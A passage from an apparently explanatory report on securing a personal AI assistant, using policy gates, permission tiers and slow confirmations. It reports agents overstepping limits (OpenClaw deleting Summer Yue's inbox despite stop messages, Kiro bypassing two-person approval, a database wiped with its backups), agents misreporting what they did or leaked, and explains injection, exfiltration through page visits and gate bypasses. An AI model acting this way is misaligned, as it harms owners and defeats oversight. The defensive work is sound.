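The third measure is to switch off the agent's outward communication while it holds private data. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then disables communication before it opens internal systems. Nadia's assistant could look up clinics on the web first and read her doctor's letter afterwards.

The switch has to be one-way because a web page from the first stage may have planted an instruction that is still in the model's context when the letter arrives. If the assistant then regained the ability to send, it could follow that instruction. To email a clinic, the assistant should start a new session containing only the text that Nadia has approved.

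Some of the ways data can leave are easy to overlook. Willison includes loading an image and offering the user a link to click. If the assistant's private answer contains an image address, Nadia's chat app may fetch the image automatically, sending any text the model put in the address to the image's server.

Meta suggests restricting a travel agent to web addresses from trusted sources, so that it can't construct its own. This stops the agent from writing the letter into an address, but its choice of page can still reveal something about the user. In a test from *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, Claude opened a website's guide for Premium customers, then told the user that it had not shared the name of their plan with the site. The site's log showed which guide it had requested. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent explicitly assured the user that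 it had disclosed no personal details. Nadia therefore can't rely on her assistant's account of what it has revealed.

An attacker could exploit such choices deliberately. An agent that opens k pages, one after another, from a list of n can send

nᵏ

different messages to anyone who sees the site's log. With 26 pages, one for each letter, ten visits are enough to spell "cardiology". For medical letters it is safer to disable browsing than to limit it.

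Nadia will sometimes need to send private data, so the designer can't block every channel permanently. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that software mark sensitive data when the agent reads it and block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. These destinations include other users' sessions, so the same check could protect the group chat. A search for copied text would miss anything the model had paraphrased, so the cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as marked.

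### What people let an assistant share

An agent that learned which data to release for each task could spare its owner many questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied how people make these decisions and whether a model can predict them. They recruited 205 US adults and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a future assistant and decided whether it could give particular data to tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. They could allow or refuse each request, either permanently or just once. A quarter of the requests included data that the task did not need.

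Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment and 22.2% in finance. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task needed them. But they often shared unnecessary data that seemed harmless, such as the name of an online workspace. When they wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. Only 18.7% of participants made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data.

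The prediction system gave a language model, o3-mini, the person's earlier decisions, some background about the person, and predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always sharing would have matched 69% of the decisions. With no record of the person's earlier decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

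When the system answered just the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of the decisions and left the rest to the user.

Across all decisions, the system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people refused to share. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, and left out anyone who gave such answers for fewer than five requests. Less settled preferences are probably harder to predict. Accuracy also varied between people, averaging 69.7% for the fifth of participants whose choices the system predicted worst.

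A data minimiser could use these predictions to select what to fetch for a routine booking, but should not use them to decide who may receive private data. The recipients in the study were tools, so a participant's willingness to give test results to a hospital booking service is not evidence of whether they would show the results to a colleague.

### Other people's secrets in the owner's mailbox

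The private tier protects Nadia's data from other people, but much of her mailbox is about other people. A friend may have written to her about a divorce, and a colleague about looking for another job. Chen and colleagues found that most assistants are designed as if a single user owned the information and had authority over it. The friend and the colleague have no say in what Nadia's assistant reads, and they may not know that she has an assistant.

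In terms of contextual integrity, Nadia is the recipient of the friend's email and the friend is its subject. The friend wrote to her in confidence and may not have expected a model company to receive it too. Owner-only access doesn't prevent this, because the agent reads the email with the owner's full permission.

An agent can also put together facts that the owner would never have connected. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and reveals that he was that person. Nadia might miss a similar connection between two emails she read months apart, but an assistant that searches her whole mailbox can find both in seconds. If she asks what her colleague is hiding, it may assemble an answer from messages that each seemed harmless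 to their senders.

There is little research on this problem. Chen and colleagues recorded 123 cases in which other people were involved with an assistant, and only 8 of these concerned people who merely appeared in a user's data.

Nadia is entitled to read her own mail, and an assistant banned from reading other people's information would be useless for that. The designer can still have the assistant fetch a friend's email only when Nadia's request calls for it, keep the contents out of long-term memory, and refuse to compile profiles of people she knows. The assistant can also remind her whose information it is before sending it to someone else. These limits don't prevent Nadia from sharing what she was told in confidence, but she could do that without an assistant too.

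### Nadia's question about her doctor's letter

Nadia first asks from her paired phone, in a chat that only she can read. The software checks the sender and the members of the chat, then starts a session without web access or a tool for sending mail. It fetches only the doctor's latest message. The assistant tells her what the doctor wrote. Even if the message contains hidden instructions, the assistant has no tool for sending data to anyone else. Her phone should not show the answer on its lock screen, where someone sitting next to her could read it.

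When Nadia asks the same question in the group chat, her partner and her colleague will also see the reply. Whether or not the doctor has written, the assistant replies that it discusses mail only in private. It can then answer in her private chat, though the group already knows from her question that she is expecting to hear from a doctor.

If Nadia wants her partner to know, she can tell him herself or order the assistant to send him the letter. That order belongs in the action tier. Because sending the letter can't be undone once he has read it, the assistant should first show her the exact text and the recipient, then wait for slow confirmation. Sending it only to him keeps it from her colleague, who would see anything the assistant posted in the group.

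## Enforcing the tiers outside the model

A designer could write all of these rules into the prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave, but the prompt can't enforce them. Suppose it includes the rules that only Nadia may hear about her mail and that the assistant must ask before it deletes anything. If the model produces a tool call that breaks one of these rules, the application still runs it, because no code checks the call against the rule. OpenClaw describes instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only".

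Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, reached a similar view from 695 publicly reported incidents. They describe a prohibition in a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others". The most common of the 12 kinds of failure they identified, with 261 incidents, was a system going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Their definition of an agent is broad, and 170 of the 261 cases involved systems that did little on their own, such as an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The counts reflect what people report, so they don't show how often agents overreach.

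### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. For weeks, Yue had used it on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete. She had then asked it to do the same for her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts as quoted by Willison (2026).

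The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue believes her instruction was lost during compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the instruction was vulnerable because it was part of the chat, and that a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived.

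The agent began to remove emails in bulk. A note in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes there, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports.

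Readers later told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware. None of her messages contained only that word. An emergency stop should not depend on a frightened owner choosing the right wording.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule. Yue herself isn't certain of the cause. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. The agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, which suggests she could recover many of them, while Wang and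 colleagues write that she irreversibly lost more than 200.

The agent then saved the rule in its memory file and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Saving the rule makes it harder to lose, but the model can still disregard it. Code that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have worked whether or not the model remembered her instruction.

### How often models overreach when nothing stops them

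Yue's inbox is a single case. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured overreach with AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks expanded from 44 documented cases. Each task has an instruction from the user, a definition of success and at least one action that would exceed the instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

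Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

| Runs compared | Share with overreach |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Malicious injection / ordinary pressure, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Overreach would cause direct harm / would not, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% / 20.8% |
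| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the configurations. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included overreach, so an owner who checks only whether the job is done would miss that the agent had not kept to its instructions.

The sandbox deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so the figures measure how well models avoid them without a gate. A product with a gate could do much better. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each, which makes the tasks harder than a typical day's errands. They therefore go too far when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

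The comparison between attacks and ordinary pressure matters most when designing a defence, because software that only looks for malicious instructions would not catch overreach caused by ordinary pressure. That pressure could come from an old note in the agent's memory, a file in its workspace or a message from another person, with nobody trying to deceive the agent.

Agents that consulted the user overreached less often, and the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. But agents were not randomly assigned to ask or stay silent, so asking may not have caused the difference. Agents may have asked more often when the limits of the task were already clear to them. Those that consulted the user still overreached in about one run in seven, so a model's habit of asking cannot replace a check in code.

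### A policy gate in pseudocode

A policy gate is ordinary program code that checks each tool call against the rules before it runs and that the model cannot change. It sits where the application receives the model's request for a tool. For Nadia's assistant, it could work like this:

```
gate(requester, recipients, tool, arguments, tier):

    if tier is missing:
        decision = DENY
    else if tier is not OPEN and requester is not the owner:
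        decision = DENY
    else if the result may be private
            and anyone except the owner can read the reply:
        decision = DENY
    else if a fixed rule forbids these arguments:
        decision = DENY

    else if tier is ACTION and the effect is irreversible:
        decision = ASK

    else:
        decision = ALLOW

    log(time, requester, recipients, tool, arguments, tier, decision)
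    return decision
```

The model chooses only the tool and its arguments. The other inputs to the decision come from the software that received the message and from the designer's stored list of tiers, so a sender can't change the decision by claiming to be Nadia in an email.

The gate checks for reasons to deny a call before it asks Nadia to confirm it. Otherwise, her colleague could trigger confirmation requests for calls the rules forbid, and she might approve one by mistake. A fixed rule on arguments might forbid payments above $500 or mail to an address she has blocked. ALLOW comes last, so a call runs only after it has passed every other check.

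| Request | Who asks, and where | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| List the assistant's tools | Colleague, group chat | Allow |
| Say when Nadia is free | Colleague, group chat | Allow |
| Report what her doctor wrote | Nadia, private chat | Allow |
| Report what her doctor wrote | Nadia, group chat | Deny |
| Archive a newsletter | Nadia, private chat | Allow |
| Archive a newsletter | Colleague, group chat | Deny |
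| Send a contract to a client | Nadia, private chat | Ask |
| Delete a folder for good | Nadia, private chat | Ask |

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) provides some evidence that the gate needs to verify who sent each message. Kodathala's gate does this and also applies rules about tools and arguments. It blocked all nine incidents tested from *Agents of Chaos*, while a gate with only argument rules blocked four. In a separate test, 15 models faced eight attacks based on the same incidents. The fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks without the gate, and no attack succeeded against any model with the gate. Kodathala designed both the gate and the tests, so an outside attacker might find gaps that these tests missed.

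The log lets Nadia see later what happened and on whose authority. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the person it acted for, the resource, the action and a number that links related steps across systems. A log of only the model's replies would be of little use, because the model's account of its actions can be wrong.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log. In Kodathala's design, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash:

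hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the owner should keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. The log also needs the protection of the private tier, since the arguments of a "send mail" call may include the whole message.

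### Where the credentials must sit

A gate checks only the calls that pass through it. Suppose Nadia's gate denies permanent deletion, but her assistant can also run commands on her computer, where a file holds her mail token. The model can write a short script that reads the token and calls the mail service directly. This doesn't require bad intent, since the model may handle the gate's refusal like any other error and look for a way around it.

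Kodathala observed this kind of bypass in tests with two agent programs. When the programs' built-in tools for commands, files and web access stayed on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action and never called the gate.

The credentials therefore belong on the gate's side, where the model and its other tools can't read them:

```
Agent's side:    model → application
                              |
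                              |  tool call without a token
                              v
Gate's side:     rules → log → credentials
                              |
                              |  approved call with a token
                              v
Services:        mail, calendar, files, bank
```

In Kodathala's design, the gate runs on a separate machine. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gate supplies its value only after authorising the call. The designer must also switch off any built-in tool that could achieve the same result another way.

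Such routes are easy to overlook. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) checked three coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome x that a configuration can bring about, it found m(x), the smallest number of participants who must act together to cause x. A participant can be the assistant, the user or a second model that reviews requests. m(x) is 1 if the assistant can act alone and 2 if it also needs the user's approval.

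OpenCode, one of the three agents, has a "Plan" mode that restricts file editing but keeps the command line, which can also edit files. In Plan mode, OpenCode could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its ordinary mode, all without the user's involvement. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the mode that asks for approval could bring about 597 outcomes. The assistant could reach 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279, which gives an average of

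(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47

participants. "Full Access" mode could bring about all 599 outcomes, and the assistant needed nobody else for any of them. The name suggests that the agent can do much more in this mode, but the main change is that it no longer needs a second key.

The agent must not hold credentials that let it carry out a confirmed action without the confirmation. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. Kiro bypassed the two-person approval normally required for changes to the live system and took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another incident, a coding agent used a token that its owner had obtained for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion of the company's live database, and the agent deleted it and its backups in about nine seconds.

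A narrower token would have prevented that deletion even without a gate. Microsoft advises every service to check permissions again on each call instead of trusting the calling software. MiniScope's smallest-scope method therefore complements the policy gate. If a mistake in Nadia's gate lets a permanent deletion through, Gmail will still block it if the token has only the modify scope.

### Progent, SEAgent and CaMeL

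Permission tiers apply the same rules to every task, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules change with the task. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so a language model proposes rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending mail, so the gate blocks the call.

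The language model that writes the rules can be deceived too, so Progent checks its proposals with a solver, a program that can compare two sets of rules exactly. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules would allow. The change takes effect automatically if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing new. If they would allow a new call, the change needs approval. The designer can send these cases to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, though the last option gives up the protection.

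Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test AgentSandbox, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but whoever approves them has to distinguish a real new need from an attack, and both can arrive in an email. A language model also writes the first set of rules, and the solver will not flag them if they are too permissive.

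SEAgent, the framework in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, records which tools, databases and other agents have passed information to the agent. It uses their labels to decide whether to block the next call, ask the user or allow it. A designer could let Nadia's assistant send mail normally but require her confirmation when it has just read a message from a stranger. Progent would need a separate condition for this, because a rule on the tool and its arguments does not cover what the agent has read.

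No attack succeeded in SEAgent's tests, which included injections, poisoned databases and requests from untrusted agents, and the protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, SEAgent assumes that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. AuthorizationBench found more overreach under ordinary pressure than under attack, and Yue's agent exceeded its task without being attacked. A SEAgent rule could still require the agent to ask before every deletion, but the tests don't show how well the framework handles overreach without an attacker.

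CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the origin of each piece of data. One model receives the owner's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model extracts details from the untrusted text but has no tools. As the program runs, other code records where each value came from and checks that record before each call. If Nadia asks the assistant to send a contract to her client, a rule can require that the address come from her or her contacts. An address from a stranger's email would fail this check even if the call otherwise looked normal.

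CaMeL's first model makes its plan before the email is read, so an injected instruction cannot add a step. For the same reason, CaMeL is a poor fit for requests such as "do what Alice's email says", where the owner wants the email to determine the steps. Progent can handle that request, but it requires an approval.

For Nadia's assistant, permission tiers can limit what it is allowed to do, and task-specific rules can restrict it further. Progent lets a designer combine the two by adding permanent rules that apply to every task. If the language model writes a task rule that is too generous, the assistant still can't delete a folder without asking her.

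### Why OpenClaw runs commands without asking

By default, an OpenClaw agent that isn't running in a sandbox can run any command on the owner's computer without approval. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the owner can instead block all commands, allow only those on a list, or have OpenClaw ask about any that are not on the list.

OpenClaw says that this default is for setups with a single trusted operator and calls it "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The default is defensible because the operator could type any of the same commands, and an agent that asked about each one would be tiresome to use. But an operator's good intentions don't prevent the model from misunderstanding a request or following an instruction in an email. Yue was a single trusted operator, and her agent removed her mail by running commands of this kind.

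If OpenClaw had required Yue's approval for every command, the agent would have had to wait before the first deletion. A list of permitted programs might not have helped, because the same mail program can search an inbox and empty it. OpenClaw also lets owners restrict a program's arguments, so an owner could permit searches but require approval for deletions.

When the owner turns on approvals in OpenClaw, each approval covers the exact command and the folder it runs in. If the command runs a script and the script changes after approval, OpenClaw refuses to run it. It also refuses by default if nobody is available to answer the approval request. These are good rules for any gate. Without the rule about changed scripts, an agent could get approval for a harmless script and then rewrite it.

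### A gate sees the call but not the purpose

When Nadia's gate receives a request to pay $80 to her electricity company, it can check the payee and the amount, but not whether she owes the money or whether a forged reminder prompted the request.

*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into a gate, found this problem in tests on AgentDojo. Without the gate, 44–47% of attacks on the banking tasks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks, but injected instructions still diverted payments to people the user had paid before. The policy permitted these payees, and the benchmark didn't count the payments as successful attacks. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The policy didn't forbid this either.

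The same limit applies when the assistant overreaches without an attacker. If Nadia asks which newsletters she could archive and the assistant archives them, the gate allows it because the action is reversible and the conversation is with the owner. The tiers limit the damage, because she can move the newsletters back, but they do not prevent the overreach. Stricter rules for each task would help, but they would require asking the owner more questions or relying more on a model to write the rules.

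Many small permitted actions can also add up to a large one. Archiving one email is easy to undo, but finding 4,000 wrongly archived emails among thousands of others could take days. The gate should therefore count calls and require Nadia's confirmation when an unusually large number arrive together.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to control, because few of their actions can be checked without knowing what is on the screen. An agent with a payment tool makes a call such as "pay $80 to the electricity company". An agent that uses the bank's website sends "click at position 412, 300", and the same click could close a cookie notice or send the money. A second model could look at the screen and guess what the button does, but the decision would again depend on a model. A designer can avoid some of the problem by using a dedicated tool where one exists and by letting the agent open only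 certain websites.

Such an agent may be able to click the button that approves its own request. On Macs, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's built-in view of the screen and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control software. OpenClaw advises owners against combining approvals with unrestricted screen control if they don't trust the model. If Nadia lets her assistant operate her computer, she should approve its requests on a device it cannot control, such as her phone.

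## Confirming actions that cannot be undone

The gate requires Nadia's confirmation before any irreversible action, so the designer has to decide which actions those are. A yes-or-no label is too crude, because some actions can be undone only partly or for a limited time. If the assistant moves an email to the trash, Nadia can get it back next week but probably not next year. If it pays the wrong plumber, she may recover most of the money after a few phone calls. The designer should record what she can restore, for how long, and how much money and effort it would take.

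### A scale of reversibility

Since the 1980s, database researchers have worked with compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate a screen, gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification, though the recipient has still read the notification.

*POLAR* (2026) scores actions from 0 to 1 based on whether they can be undone or only compensated for. An action that can be fully undone gets a starting weight w. If it can be undone only within some limit, such as a deadline, the score is w within the limit and 0 past it. If compensation recovers all but a share l of the value, the score is w × (1 − l). Actions with no remedy get 0. With w = 1, a hotel booking that costs 15% to cancel would score 0.85.

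| Action | What the owner can restore | For how long | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an email to the trash | The whole message | Until the service empties the trash, often after 30 days | Seconds |
| Delete a folder permanently | Nothing, unless a backup exists | As long as the backup lasts | Minutes with a backup, otherwise the contents |
| Send a message | Nothing once someone has read it, though a correction may help | Seconds, if the service delays sending | From slight embarrassment to a legal dispute |
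| Make a payment | Sometimes the money | Until the deadline for a refund or dispute | Fees and phone calls, or the whole sum |
| Change a password | Access to the account | While the owner knows the new password or controls the recovery method | Seconds, or days of dealing with the provider |

Some payments are much easier to reverse than others. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik warns that bank transfers, and anything outside a company's own systems, are harder to reverse than changes to its files. Anyone who knows the new password can easily reverse a password change, but Nadia won't know it if an attacker made the change through the agent.

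A command's name can overstate or understate its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, because restoring a local file doesn't retract a release that has already gone out. Deleting a Gmail label looks trivial and leaves every message in place, but afterwards Nadia can't tell which ones had the label.

The designer also can't rely on the agent to identify which actions are reversible. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore requires a machine-readable declaration of each tool's recovery method. It sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default requires user confirmation for R2 and above.

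Whether an action can be undone doesn't tell us how severe it is. *Can You Undo It?* points out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. If the assistant cancels Nadia's order for medicine, she can reorder within a minute, but the medicine may arrive three days late.

### Slow confirmation, step by step

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals that failed to control what an agent did. Thirteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, and the vendors have fixed all 17. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. Several steps of a slow confirmation prevent these failures.

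Suppose that Nadia has told her assistant to send the contract to her client.

1. The agent prepares the complete email, with its recipient and attachment, and passes it to the gate without sending it. Nadia can then judge a finished action instead of a plan that may still change.
2. The gate freezes the exact contents by storing a copy and its hash, and will later send only that copy. This stops anyone from swapping the attachment after she approves. In one advisory, OpenClaw ran an approved script whose contents had changed since the approval.
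3. The gate's code tells Nadia the effect in plain words, such as "Email contract-v3.pdf to Ana Ortiz. You cannot take it back." The model doesn't write this text, so it can't describe the action wrongly. The display must also be complete. The coding tool Cursor once showed users a command but hid some of its arguments.
4. Nadia approves through a channel that the agent can't write to, such as an app on her phone that asks for her fingerprint. If a "yes" in the chat were enough, a manipulated agent might find a way to produce one.
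5. A waiting period runs, and Nadia can cancel with one tap. She has time to remember that the client asked for a different version. If someone else approved the request on her phone, a notice on her laptop gives her a chance to stop it.
6. The gate checks permissions again. Nadia may have withdrawn the assistant's access to her mail since she approved. In another advisory, OpenClaw ran a queued action although the operator had tightened the policy in the meantime.
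7. The gate marks the approval as used and sends the email once. A retry after a network error then can't send the contract twice or pay an invoice twice. If the connection fails and the gate doesn't know whether the email went out, it should look in the sent folder before it asks Nadia for a new approval.

If Nadia never answers, the agent doesn't act. A message such as "I will delete this folder at six unless you object" would treat her silence as consent, when she might be asleep or have a flat battery. Her silence lets the action proceed only during the waiting period, because by then she has already said yes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental filesystem that follows the same rule and denies a request if the user doesn't answer in time.

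### Checking permission at the moment of execution

The second permission check needs a precise rule. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorisation, lets an action take effect only if one complete justification meets every condition at that moment:

- the approval still stands
- the facts it depended on still hold
- any earlier steps it required are complete
- it covers exactly this action
- the route by which the action arrived is still permitted.

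If 𝒞 is the set of available justifications, and V(J, s) means that justification J meets condition s, the rule is

∃J ∈ 𝒞 such that V(J, s) holds for every s.

A gate that checked each condition separately could combine parts of different approvals. Suppose Nadia approves version 1 of the contract, then approves version 2, then withdraws her approval of version 2. The gate would find that her approval of version 1 is still active and that her withdrawn approval matches the current version, so it would send version 2 against her instructions.

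Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behaved when authority changed during a task. The system prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or could look up the current status with a tool. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorised action when no gate stopped it.

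| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. The results without a signal make the models look worse than they should, because in many of those runs the agent could not have discovered the change. Use of the status tool is a fairer test. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12.

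Notices clearly help the stronger models, but an owner can withdraw permission after the agent last checks. LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, ran approved calls without rechecking permission. In 23 test runs, it made 28 changes that were no longer authorised. The model had no turn between the owner withdrawing permission and the call running, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have prevented these changes.

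A refusal at the last moment doesn't have to end the task. In another test, agents had to fix a software bug and publish the result, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live version without telling them. Without a permission check, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the live version in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of the 12 runs they followed their instructions to publish instead to a test version, for which they had separate permission. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing.

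The protected systems let no unauthorised action through, but the experiment guaranteed this result by scoring actions with the same rule that the systems enforced. A real gate can still fail if its designer forgets a relevant fact. The check takes little time. An operation of about 50 milliseconds took, on average, less than a millisecond longer with Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker than with a simpler one.

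Ideally the check and the action are one indivisible operation, so that nothing can change between them. Nadia's gate can't do this with Gmail, which has no record of her approvals. The gate can only check immediately before it calls Gmail, which leaves a gap of a fraction of a second.

### Apple's one-hour delay

Millions of people already have a slow confirmation step on their iPhones, called Stolen Device Protection. Apple introduced it in response to thieves who watched someone type a passcode and then stole the phone. With the passcode, they could empty bank accounts and turn off the service that locates the phone, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). Apple made the protection the default in 2026.

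Under the procedure in Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, changing the Apple Account password away from a familiar place, such as home or work, requires a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and a second check. The same applies to changing the passcode or adding a fingerprint. A thief who knows the passcode fails the first check. If the thief forces the owner to pass it, the owner still has an hour to get away and mark the phone as lost.

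The hour is useful only because the owner can act during it. A gate that started a waiting period without telling Nadia would only postpone the damage. Apple also applies the delay to turning the protection off, and a personal agent needs the same rule. Otherwise, an attacker who had Nadia's phone could turn off her confirmations and then empty her account.

Apple's delay is a better precedent for stopping theft than for catching mistakes. A thief should fail the check of the owner's face, but Nadia may have approved a mistaken payment herself before the wait begins. The wait then helps only if she looks at the payment again.

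Even when the protection is against theft, it can inconvenience the phone's owner. Fleishman (2026) defends the feature in *Why Stolen Device Protection makes Passwords safer* but admits that it may have irritated readers. A university help desk found that even a harmless chore, removing a work email account from the phone, triggered the one-hour delay, according to USNH's *Mobile*. Apple reduces the nuisance by waiving the extra steps in familiar places by default, but this also waives them for a partner at home who knows the passcode. The owner can choose to require the steps everywhere.

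### Urgent tasks, absent owners and stale approvals

A one-hour waiting period is too long if Nadia's flight has just been cancelled and only three seats remain on the next one. The wait should depend on what she could lose, so ten seconds may be enough for a message to her partner. She can also approve a narrow range of actions in advance, such as "rebook me on any flight tonight for under $400". The gate then checks each booking against that range, and the approval expires at midnight. If neither works, she can book the seat herself, since the delay applies only to the assistant.

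Confirmation is harder when the owner is absent. If Nadia is on a ten-hour flight without internet access, the assistant cannot pay a bill due that evening unless she approved it before take-off. It can prepare the payment, continue with other work and ask again when she lands. She may have to pay a late fee, but that is usually better than letting the assistant treat her absence as permission.

Approvals also become outdated. A longer waiting period makes it more likely that a price, an address or the contract itself will change before the action runs. Every approval should therefore expire shortly after the waiting period ends.

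An agent can make its own approvals stale. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each of the five models requested two changes to the same support ticket at once, and both were approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the second approval no longer applied and the gate correctly blocked that change. Strict matching can also block harmless changes, which the owner then has to approve again. Some were blocked because someone had edited a field that the agent never read.

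### Making actions reversible instead

If the designer can turn an irreversible action into a reversible one, Nadia doesn't need to confirm it at all.

Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when agents damage files beyond recovery. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents misusing files, covering 13 agent programs. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

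Among cases where the report made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved files that the user couldn't fully recover. Recovery took substantial effort in another 29% and was easy in 31%. People are probably more likely to post about a permanent loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is likely lower. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. An owner with a 30-day trash folder therefore can't rely on the agent to tell her when she needs to restore something from it.

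Asking for approval had often failed too. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. One request to replace a single word in a file showed a long line of code that few users could have checked.

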